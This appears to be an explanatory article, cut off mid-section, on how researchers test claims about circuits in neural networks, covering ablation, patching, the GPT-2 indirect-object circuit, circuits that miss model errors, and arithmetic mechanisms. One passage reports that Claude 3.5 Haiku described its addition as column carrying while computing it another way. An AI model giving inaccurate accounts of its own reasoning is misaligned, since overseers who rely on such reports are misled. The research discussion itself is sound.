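# Attributing roles to the components of a neural network when its true algorithm is unknown

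## What a claim about a circuit says and what would make it true

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to describe the internal computations of neural networks as algorithms a person could follow. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. It has a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by a training process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only this process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

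In a typical finding, researchers identify a few components, meaning parts of the network that they can alter separately, and assign each one a role in producing some behaviour. For example, one component detects a repeated name and another copies a name to the output. Such findings are hard to check because researchers have no ground truth, or independently known correct description of the algorithm, to compare them with.

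### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds its results to the vector at each position rather than replacing it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture this way. The description is useful because the final vector equals the original token vector plus everything the components added, so a researcher can ask what each component contributed.

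Attention heads, one of the two kinds of component in each layer, move information from one position in the text to another. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. The weights determine where the head draws information from, and they depend on how well the current position's query vector matches the key vectors at these positions. Each position also has a value vector, which carries the information the head can pass on. The head averages the value vectors using the weights, transforms the result, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position.

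An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. It expands the vector at each position into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), MLPs often transform features of the text and retrieve facts, while attention routes and combines information.

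After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known worked example. It studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences,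 which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable as the other name. The model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

A model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges connect the output of one component to the input of another. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and edges that a researcher claims is responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers test the claim by switching off everything else, which they can do in more than one way.

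Ablating a component means overwriting its activation (the values it outputs on a given input) and letting the rest of the network run. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Wang and colleagues found this noisy in practice, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference sentences, which removes whatever varies between those sentences and keeps whatever they share. If a head outputs a name, the average preserves the information that there is a name but removes which name it is. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the IOI sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice. Resampling ablation uses the component's activation on a single other prompt,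 which *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the donor.

Activation patching uses the same operation but takes the replacement activation from a carefully chosen input. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example with the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The experimenter runs the model on the singular phrase, inserts one neuron's activation from the plural phrase, and records how much the metric changes. A large change means that the neuron strongly influences the choice of verb for this pair of inputs. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is narrower. It changes only what one head passes to a chosen destination and freezes the other heads, which excludes effects that pass through a third head.

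### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the direct route from each head to the logits and found three heads whose removal lowered the logit difference sharply and two whose removal raised it. They then looked for the heads that influence the queries of the first three, and finally for the heads that feed into those. They ended with 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

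| Group | Heads | Role according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has already occurred |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, a second route to the same signal |
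| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the sentence, lower the name movers' attention to "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

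Wang and colleagues unexpectedly found backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because these other heads made up for the loss.

The circuit contains only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left every MLP running. Ablating any single MLP except the first mostly did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The 26-head circuit therefore describes how names move between positions, but not what the MLPs it depends on contribute.

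Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Marks and colleagues use a normalised score:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅)

For the IOI task, m is the mean logit difference, written m_C for the circuit alone, m_M for the full model, and m_∅ for the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. Subtracting m_∅ removes the performance that remains when the model has only average information about the task and none about the particular sentence. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model on this metric, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. Marks and colleagues report a score of 0.21 for an 86-node circuit for subject–verb agreement.

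Wang and colleagues used a simpler version of F. Their circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it reaches 87% of the model's value, which equals F if m_∅ is zero. Here m_∅ should be close to zero, since averaged activations carry almost no information about which name repeats. The score can also exceed 1. Without its two negative name movers, the circuit has a logit difference of 4.07, or 114% of the full model's, which makes it better at the task but a worse copy of the model.

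### Location, algorithm and role

The sentence "these 26 heads perform indirect object identification by finding the repeated name and copying the other one" contains three claims: that the computation happens in these heads, that it follows a certain algorithm, and that each head plays a certain role. These claims need separate tests, because the heads can be correctly identified even if the algorithm or roles attributed to them are wrong.

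**Location.** Barez and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it receives activations from a corrupted input, and necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour. A claim about location predicts both results, but nothing about names, copying or duplicates. The IOI circuit is fairly sufficient, at 87%. Necessity is harder to test because of redundancy. Someone who ablated only the three name movers in the full model would have seen the 5% drop and concluded that they hardly matter.

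For this reason Wang and colleagues added a stricter requirement, completeness: the circuit and the full model should still behave alike after any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. The circuit passed this test when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. There is therefore good support for the claim that these heads can do most of the task, but not for the claim that they are all the heads the model uses for it.

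Any result about location also depends on the kind of ablation and the prompts used. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that ablating a circuit shows that the chosen ablation has an effect on the tested prompts, but does not yet show that the behaviour is located in that circuit and nowhere else. Sheng and Fu (2026) describe an example from the IOI task in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. A researcher can build the reference sentences by swapping the two names or by altering the template, and different heads can look necessary depending on that choice.

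Wang and colleagues state the algorithm in three steps: identify all the names so far, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. The claim can be tested through the algorithm's intermediate results. If some heads carry the intermediate result "John is the repeated name", then replacing their activations with ones that indicate Mary is the repeated name should make the model answer "John".

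The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues reversed each signal by patching in activations from altered sentences. With both signals intact, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.55. Reversing the identity signal alone reduced this difference to 1.77, reversing the position signal alone took it to −0.99, and reversing both took it to −3.16, so the wrong name's logit was then higher by almost as much as the right name's had been.

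This supports the outline of the algorithm and corrects a detail. The model combines two instructions, "ignore John" and "ignore the name in second place", and relies more on the second. Its correct answers could not have revealed this, because both instructions give the same answer on every ordinary IOI sentence.

An algorithm also implies how the model should behave on unusual inputs. If a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes between the two clauses, both names occur twice, and the three steps leave no name to output. GPT-2 small then ranks the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeats John instead, the figure is 0.4%. The model gets worse where the algorithm fails, but it still answers correctly in most cases, so it must be doing something the three steps omit.

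A claim about a role concerns what one component does with its inputs, whatever the rest of the circuit does. "Name mover" means that a head copies whichever name it attends to. Attention patterns alone cannot establish this. The three heads attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, but a head might attend to a name and pass on something else about it. If the label is right, a head that attended fully to any name would move that name to the top of the output. Wang and colleagues simulated this from the head's own weights and found the name among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

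The other labels have weaker support. For the duplicate-token heads, Wang and colleagues checked attention patterns on random text and say they omitted further checks of the weights for lack of time. The induction heads are named after heads in earlier work that continue repeated sequences. In this circuit their output serves as a pointer to a position, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. The eight backup heads share a label, although only four closely resemble name movers.

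Researchers also tend to apply role labels beyond the inputs that suggested them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in another small model, Pythia-160M, that an earlier study of the IOI task had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may be wrong, or it may be right for IOI sentences and misleading elsewhere. A claim about a role that does not specify which inputs it covers leaves both possibilities open.

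### Why the weights do not settle the matter

Researchers don't know the true algorithm of GPT-2 small, even though they have more access to the model than most sciences have to what they study. Anyone with the weights can compute every activation on any input and rerun the model with any part altered.

The weights completely describe the computation as a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. A description like "Remove the names that occur twice" groups many of these operations into one step and leaves out whatever doesn't matter to that step. The weights don't show where one step ends and the next begins, or which details can be left out, so researchers have to propose a grouping and then test it.

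Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare mechanistic interpretability to turning a program's binary code back into readable source code. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, trace a similar comparison to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. The comparison captures the difficulty, since a person can have every byte of a program and no idea what it does. It fails in one respect, because a program's reconstructed source code could in principle be compared with the original, while a trained network never had source code.

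Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that had learned modular addition, which wraps around as hours do on a clock. A person might do the sum with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers using waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, even though they had access to every weight from the start.

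In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular methods of analysing brain data to a classical microprocessor. Engineers understand this device at every level, and the two could perform any experiment they liked on it. According to *A dynamical perspective*, an article on gene expression in single cells, the methods did not yield a satisfying explanation of how the chip works. Jonas and Kording could recognise the failure because they already knew how the chip worked. If they had been studying a trained network whose algorithm was unknown, they might have mistaken a plausible but wrong account for a correct one.

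Since there is no source code for a circuit claim to match, the claim is true for practical purposes if ablations, patches and new inputs have the effects it predicts over a stated range of inputs and interventions. This standard is demanding, but more than one claim may meet it. Sheng and Fu argue that preserving a behaviour does not single out one circuit, so a claim should specify which object the researcher extracted, how, and by what comparison. Haklay and colleagues add that equally valid explanations may differ in their level of abstraction.

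### What researchers use in place of ground truth

When the true algorithm is unknown, the easiest thing to compare a circuit with is the model's own output. On most of their tasks, Geng and colleagues score a circuit by how often it gives the same answer as the intact model, mistakes included. An explanation should reproduce the mistakes, since a circuit that corrected them would describe a different system. Their version of the IOI circuit agrees with the model on 99% of new prompts. This is compatible with the 87% that Wang and colleagues report for logit difference, because agreement measures only which name is preferred, while logit difference also measures by how much. Matching outputs can show that a circuit behaves like the model on the tested prompts under the chosen ablation, but not that it uses the same algorithm, since different algorithms can give the same answers. Geng and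 colleagues also show that a faithfulness score can favour the circuit that reproduces the model's answers less well.

Researchers also commonly check a claim about a circuit against an analysis that experts have already published. Haklay and colleagues collected six such analyses and tested whether an AI agent could arrive at the same roles for the same components. Agreement is some evidence that the roles are correct if the two investigations were independent, but they may not be. The language model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised the published answer on at least one task. The experts can also be wrong or incomplete. In a published circuit for tracking which object is in which box, several heads did not consistently behave as their label implied.

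Papers also differ in how they define the same published circuit. The IOI circuit has 26 heads in seven groups in the original paper. Haklay and colleagues list 18 heads in six groups, which matches the original count without the backup heads, and Geng and colleagues represent the circuit as 963 connections. A new method could therefore match one version but not another. Geng and colleagues therefore score the published circuits alongside competing ones, without assuming that the published ones must score higher.

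The last substitute is to write the program first and then compile it into a network's weights, or train a network to follow it, so that the correct account exists before the investigation starts. Only then can a researcher compare a proposed circuit with a known answer, step by step and component by component. A match shows that the method finds the mechanism in networks built this way, but doesn't establish that it would do so in GPT-2 small, which was built differently.

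## The intended algorithm and the algorithm the network learned

A researcher who studies a trained network usually knows what it is supposed to do, and that knowledge suggests an algorithm. If a network answers addition problems, for example, column addition with carrying is a natural guess. The guess can be wrong even when nearly all the answers are right, because different procedures can agree on most inputs. Four things are easy to confuse here:

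- The task is the behaviour that someone wants or studies, such as judging whether two numbers add up to at least 100.
- The labelling rule determines which answer counts as correct for each input. It fixes the answers but not a method for reaching them.
- The researcher's algorithm is the procedure a person would write to do the task.
- The learned algorithm is the procedure the trained network actually carries out, including when it errs.

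The task, the labels and the researcher's own ideas all suggest an intended algorithm, though perhaps not the same one. Mechanistic interpretability aims instead to describe the algorithm the network learned. With language models, even the labels come from outside the training process. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small to predict the next token of ordinary text. Researchers who later chose to study its behaviour on IOI sentences added the rule that "Mary" is the correct answer in such a sentence.

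### A network that ignores the carry

Suppose a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and should answer yes if their sum is at least 100. One program might add the ones digits, carry if necessary, and add the tens digits. Another might subtract the first number from 100 and check whether the second is at least as large as the result. Both programs give the correct answer for every pair, so we cannot tell from the labels which one the network uses, if it uses either.

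Now suppose the network has learned a simpler rule, which is to add the two tens digits and output yes if they sum to at least 10. This rule works when the tens digits sum to 10 or more, since the total is then at least 100, and when they sum to 8 or less, since the total is then at most 80 + 18 = 98. It fails only when the tens digits sum to 9 and the ones digits sum to at least 10. For example, 47 and 56 total 103, but their tens digits sum to 9, so the network outputs no.

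Ten pairs of tens digits sum to 9, and 45 of the 100 pairs of ones digits sum to at least 10. The two rules therefore differ on 10 × 45 = 450 of the 10,000 possible inputs and agree on the other 95.5%. A researcher who tries 20 random pairs has about a 40% chance (0.955²⁰) of seeing no difference, and would need to try 66 to bring that chance below 5%. A single pair such as 47 and 56 would expose the difference, but a researcher would only think of choosing it after suspecting that the network ignores the ones digits.

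Many studies analyse only inputs that the model answers correctly, to reduce noise. Here that filter would remove all 450 pairs on which the two rules differ, because the network gets them all wrong. The rules give identical answers on the remaining 9,550 pairs.

A researcher could still distinguish the rules with an intervention. For 42 and 51, both rules correctly give no. Patching in the ones digits 7 and 6 from another correctly answered pair, such as 17 and 26, should change the answer to yes if the network uses column addition, but leave it at no if the network uses the tens-digit rule. This experiment also requires the researcher to have thought of an alternative to the intended algorithm.

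### Two networks with secret labelling functions

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set two public challenges that separated the labelling rule from the learned algorithm in real networks. He trained each network on labels from a secret function and asked others to recover the function's code and explain how the network worked. He writes in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023) that he wanted problems the solvers had not picked themselves, because he thought much of the field relied on cherry-picked models and tasks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges, the second with reservations.

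The first network classified images of handwritten digits. The secret function compared each image with one reference image by adding up the differences between their pixels. It assigned the label 1 if the total was small or large, and 0 if it was in between. The solvers found that some neurons detected the reference image and others detected its negative, and that activity in either group led to the label 1.

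They described the similarity with a different formula, a sum of products of pixel values, but the two formulas are equivalent if every pixel of the reference image is black or white. They also tested their account with causal scrubbing, replacing each neuron's activation with its activation on another image for which the account predicted a similar value. About 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He regretted having published the reference image as a hint, because it let one person find the labelling function just by playing with the model, without any account of the mechanism.

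The opposite happened in the second challenge. A one-layer transformer received two integers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and output 0 or 1. The secret function computed a score. It added 3 if x² was less than 200√y, subtracted 2 if y² was less than 600√x, and added a term that cycled through eight values as x^1.5 grew. If the score was then below −3 and x + y was less than 133, it added 5.5. The label was 0 if the final score was negative and 1 otherwise. After training on half of the pairs, the network labelled about 97% of the other half correctly.

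Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that the network had not learned this function. Attention seemed to matter little, because with all attention weights frozen at their averages, the network still labelled 92.7% of all pairs correctly, compared with 98.6% normally. In the frozen version, the vector after the attention layer is a constant plus one contribution from x and one from y. Two directions in this vector act as filters, each passing some pairs and blocking others, and the MLP outputs 1 when both filters pass the pair.

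The solvers then ran causal scrubbing on the full network, replacing everything that was irrelevant according to their account, and accuracy fell only to 94.1%. They concluded that the network had memorised its training pairs in a compressed form and labelled most new pairs by interpolating between the memorised ones. If so, nobody could recover the secret code from the weights.

Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He judged the account of the mechanism thorough, but it did not provide the code that the challenge asked for or explain why the network's errors lay only near the curved boundaries between regions with different labels. He concluded more generally that if networks often interpolate between examples, researchers who expect to find a neat program inside them are looking for the wrong kind of thing.

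A later analyst of the same network thought it did contain a coherent algorithm. For any fixed x, the labels follow one of six patterns as y increases: all 0, all 1, or a switch at one or two points, starting from either label. In the analyst's view, the network uses x to select a pattern and then compares y with the switching points. The sum of four neurons, chosen by hand from 1,024, matched the network's answers on 98.7% of pairs.

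The analyst also found more structure in the attention layer. Averaging the attention of all eight heads reduced agreement with the intact network to 92.9%, but averaging only six and leaving the other two untouched kept it at 98.9%. Casper found the case for this structure compelling and noted how different the two accounts were. The analyst was not certain of the new account and suggested that the network might follow rules for each row while finding the switching points by interpolation.

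The secret function was public by this time but did not settle the disagreement. Its code labels every pair correctly, but according to both analyses, the network computes its labels in some other way. A known labelling rule is therefore not ground truth for the algorithm the network learned.

### Circuits that leave out the model's errors

Errors are good evidence about a learned algorithm because they show where it departs from the intended one. But they are rare on many tasks that researchers study, so they hardly affect an average score. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore separated the prompts that the full model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, and measured how often circuits give the same answer as the model on each set.

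Zhang and colleagues tested the published 26-head circuit and circuits found by three automated methods on 100,000 IOI prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 884 wrong. ACDC removes connections one by one if the output barely changes, EAP-IG estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning trains an on/off switch for each connection. The model and each circuit chose between the two names in the sentence, so a circuit agrees with the model on an error only if it also picks the repeated name. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each circuit agreed with the model under mean ablation. The last two columns compare errors with correct answers that had equally small margins between the two names.

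| Circuit | Model correct | Model wrong | Model correct, equally close | Model wrong, equally close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 14.8 |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.1 | 11.3 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1 | 41.7 | 81.9 | 42.4 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.0 | 11.1 |

The published circuit has a faithfulness score of 0.956 in this experiment, and its overall agreement with the model is 98.8%. A trivial program that always printed the correct name would agree with the model slightly more often, 99.1% of the time, because that is how often the model is right. The program would reproduce none of the model's errors and contain no information about GPT-2 small. High overall agreement on this task is therefore weak evidence that a circuit captures the learned algorithm.

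When the model answers "John" and the circuit answers "Mary", the circuit does the task better but leaves out whatever in the network produced "John". Explaining the tens-digit network as column addition has the same fault, because column addition adds 47 and 56 correctly and the network doesn't. Such an explanation also can't be used to diagnose the failure, because the failure disappears when the circuit replaces the model.

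The gap could arise simply because a model's errors tend to be close calls, in which the margin between the top two logits is so small that any slight disturbance can flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired errors with correct answers whose margins were within 0.1 logits of theirs, and found partners for 805 of the 884 errors. On multiple-choice science questions, the difference in margins accounted for several of the gaps. One circuit for Llama-3.1 8B agreed with the model on 54.9% of the model's errors and 80.0% of its correct answers overall, but on only 46.7% of the correct answers with matched margins.

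On IOI the gaps shrank but remained large (see the table). Random disturbance would not explain them, because with two possible answers it should push agreement on close calls towards 50%, and the published circuit agrees with the model on only 15% of the model's errors. Ablating the rest of the network pushes the answer towards the correct name.

All three methods are designed to match the model's full output distribution, so a bias towards correct answers in the methods does not explain why the automated circuits missed the model's errors. The rarity of errors does not fully explain it either. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in the ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On one set of science questions, 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors by the model Gemma-2,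 yet the circuit reproduced only 54.4% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 80.3% of its correct ones.

The shortfall did not appear in a task about completing Python documentation, where an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

#### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that produce the missing IOI errors. They started from the published circuit and searched over all 144 heads, each at particular positions in the sentence. The search rewarded agreement on errors and penalised additional heads and losses on correct answers. It made 63 additions, each restoring one head at one kind of position.

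On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, these additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. In a control test, random additions of the same structure reached between 17.3% and 41.3% on errors. A second control, adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name, reached 20.4% with the same drop in agreement on correct answers, so the gain does not come from a general bias towards the wrong name.

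Many of the 137 newly reproduced errors depend on a word that the intended algorithm doesn't use. In a sentence like "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the added heads carry information about the object, "bone". This changes the output of the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy "Courtney".

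When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from the object word with that from "snack", the circuit gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the S-inhibition outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object word's influence therefore passes through these heads. Another route runs through five heads in the first layer, which alter how later heads find the correct name. Patching in this change alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

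The rule "Remove the name that occurs twice and output the other" does not mention the object, so a researcher who analysed only correct answers would have had little reason to look for the object's influence. Zhang and colleagues traced mechanisms in one circuit on one task, and do not claim that these generalise. They also treat reproducing errors as a necessary test but not a sufficient one. In another experiment, they added a fitted constant to each answer option of a circuit for science questions. This raised agreement on errors from 38.5% to 62.8%, but a correction to the output does not explain what happens inside the model.

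### How language models do arithmetic

Arithmetic has an unusually clear intended algorithm. Children learn to add column by column from the right and to carry when a column exceeds 9. Researchers have looked for the procedure that language models use instead, and have described some of the same models differently.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe how language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", using numbers small enough to be single tokens. In Llama3-8B, their main example, they found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96, and the score stayed high when they kept only about 200 neurons in each of the model's middle and late layers. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between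 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even operands or to particular last digits. The correct number gets a small boost from many of these rules, and no single rule determines the answer.

An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. Nikankin and colleagues tested these labels by ablating all the neurons of one type. On prompts where the rule should apply, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other prompts. This supports the assigned roles, but people chose the list of possible rules in advance. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may impose their own abstractions on a model this way.

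Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more unified procedure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They propose that these models represent a number a by its size and its position on several circles:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix that places these values in the residual stream. On the circle with T = 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so the angle depends only on the last digit. Turning by 6 steps and then by 9 gives 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, or the digit 5. In this account, attention heads in GPT-J bring the representations of a and b to the final position, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the representation of a + b, and later layers turn that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name used in earlier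 work for a method of modular addition in small networks.

Their evidence for the representation is strong. They replaced GPT-J's activation for a with an approximation built from the nine values in the formula, and at the best layer this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for a standard statistical compression to nine dimensions. The evidence for the procedure is weaker, because they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. They suspect that the MLPs use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They also say the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods working together, particularly in Llama3.1-8B, where the representation of a + b had less causal effect.

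The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when the sum ends in 5 follows what Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic, and it also picks out one point on the circle with T = 10. A neuron that responds to a range of results uses the size of the number. The accounts differ on how the model gets from the operands to the sum. It might rotate points on circles, or it might look up the results for combinations of digits and ranges and then write them in circular form. Finding the step missing from the trigonometric account would settle which it does.

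Both studies also restricted their patching experiments to correctly answered prompts. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the 10,000 addition problems correctly, so the main causal evidence for the Clock algorithm excludes about 1,950 problems. Nikankin and colleagues separately compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones. The incorrect answers had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, which ruled out a simple lack of rules for those problems. However, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support in these cases. This broadly explains why the model fails, but it does not predict which wrong number the model will give.

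#### What a model writes about its own method

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their company, Anthropic. They replaced its MLP neurons with a larger set of more interpretable units, called features, and traced how these influence each other. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel path combines the last digits, 6 and 9, through a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, and establishes that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

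When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They found that the same features were active when the model produced the 95 in this conversation. They interpret this to mean that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. The model's explanation therefore describes the intended algorithm, and a researcher would be wrong to take it as confirmation that the model uses column addition.

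Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method uses features that only approximate the original model, and they report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the addition-table feature has independent causal support. It is also active when the model predicts the year of a journal volume from the volume number and the journal's founding date. In one such case, replacing the 6 + 9 feature with the 9 + 9 feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

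Errors could help to choose between such accounts, but a single error often isn't enough. If the rough estimate for 36 + 59 were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. Column addition with a forgotten carry also gives 85. Distinguishing the two would take many problems, because a forgotten carry always makes the answer too small and only affects sums that need a carry, while a poor estimate could make the answer too large or too small on any sum.

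#### Results from 2026

Several studies from 2026 show that the obvious algorithm can be the wrong one. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 to February. The natural hypothesis was that it moves six steps around a circle of twelve months, because it represents months in a circle and small networks trained on modular addition also compute with circles.

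Patching in both directions showed this. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to a question about months, and activations from the August question tended to make it answer 14 to an addition problem. Sums such as 3 and 15 were still distinct at this stage, although both correspond to March. The mechanism includes 28 neurons in one MLP layer, in groups that each handle a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. This fits parts of both earlier accounts, since a small set of specialised neurons computes a sum in circular form.

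Feucht and colleagues also examined the model's mistakes. When the model named the wrong month, such as when asked for the month twenty months after October, patching revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions. In those cases the addition had worked and the conversion to a month had failed. An account based on a circle of twelve months has no separate conversion step that could fail.

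For longer sums, some evidence suggests that models do represent something like a carry, though not reliably. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes many wrong digits to an error in a hidden carry value. These errors cluster near the boundaries between neighbouring digits in the model's internal space, while other errors are more scattered. However, the carry is partly an assumption of the analysis, which infers it from the output digit by presuming that the model added the column itself correctly. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that errors at certain difficult carries often fit the pattern expected if each such carry failed independently with the same probability.

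The learned algorithm also depends on how numbers are split into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When the answer spanned several tokens, the models had to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and they developed circular representations. When the answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and the models' representations depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

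*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small network trained on multiplication builds an explicit representation of the carry if the problems are suitably formatted. According to the paper, this does not conflict with the heuristics found in large language models, because those models' training data never required systematic carrying.

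## From causal effect to functional role

A researcher who has set the intended algorithm aside still has to work out what each component does. Most of the evidence comes from changing a component's activation and measuring what happens to the output. Suppose that patching one head in GPT-2 small makes "Mary" less likely on IOI prompts, and the researcher concludes that the head copies names. This conclusion depends on five claims:

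1. Changing the head's activation changes the output on these prompts.
2. The model relies on the head for this output when nobody intervenes.
3. The head carries the information that differs between the original prompt and the one that supplied the new activation.
4. The head copies that information to the output and doesn't do something else with it.
5. The head does the same on other inputs.

The patching result establishes only the first claim. Each of the others can be false even if the effect is large and the experiment was done correctly.

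### Corrupting and restoring a component

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two directions of patching, noising and denoising. Both need a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts a component's activation from the corrupted one. If the behaviour disappears, the original activation was necessary for it. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts the component's clean activation. If the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

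The two directions can give opposite results. For example, two components, A and B, might both have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and together determine the output. The table shows the results of patching A alone. Patching B alone gives the same results.

| How A and B produce the output | Corrupt A on the clean prompt | Restore A on the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
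| OR: either is enough | 1 → 1, no effect | 0 → 1, full effect |
| AND: both are needed | 1 → 0, full effect | 0 → 0, no effect |
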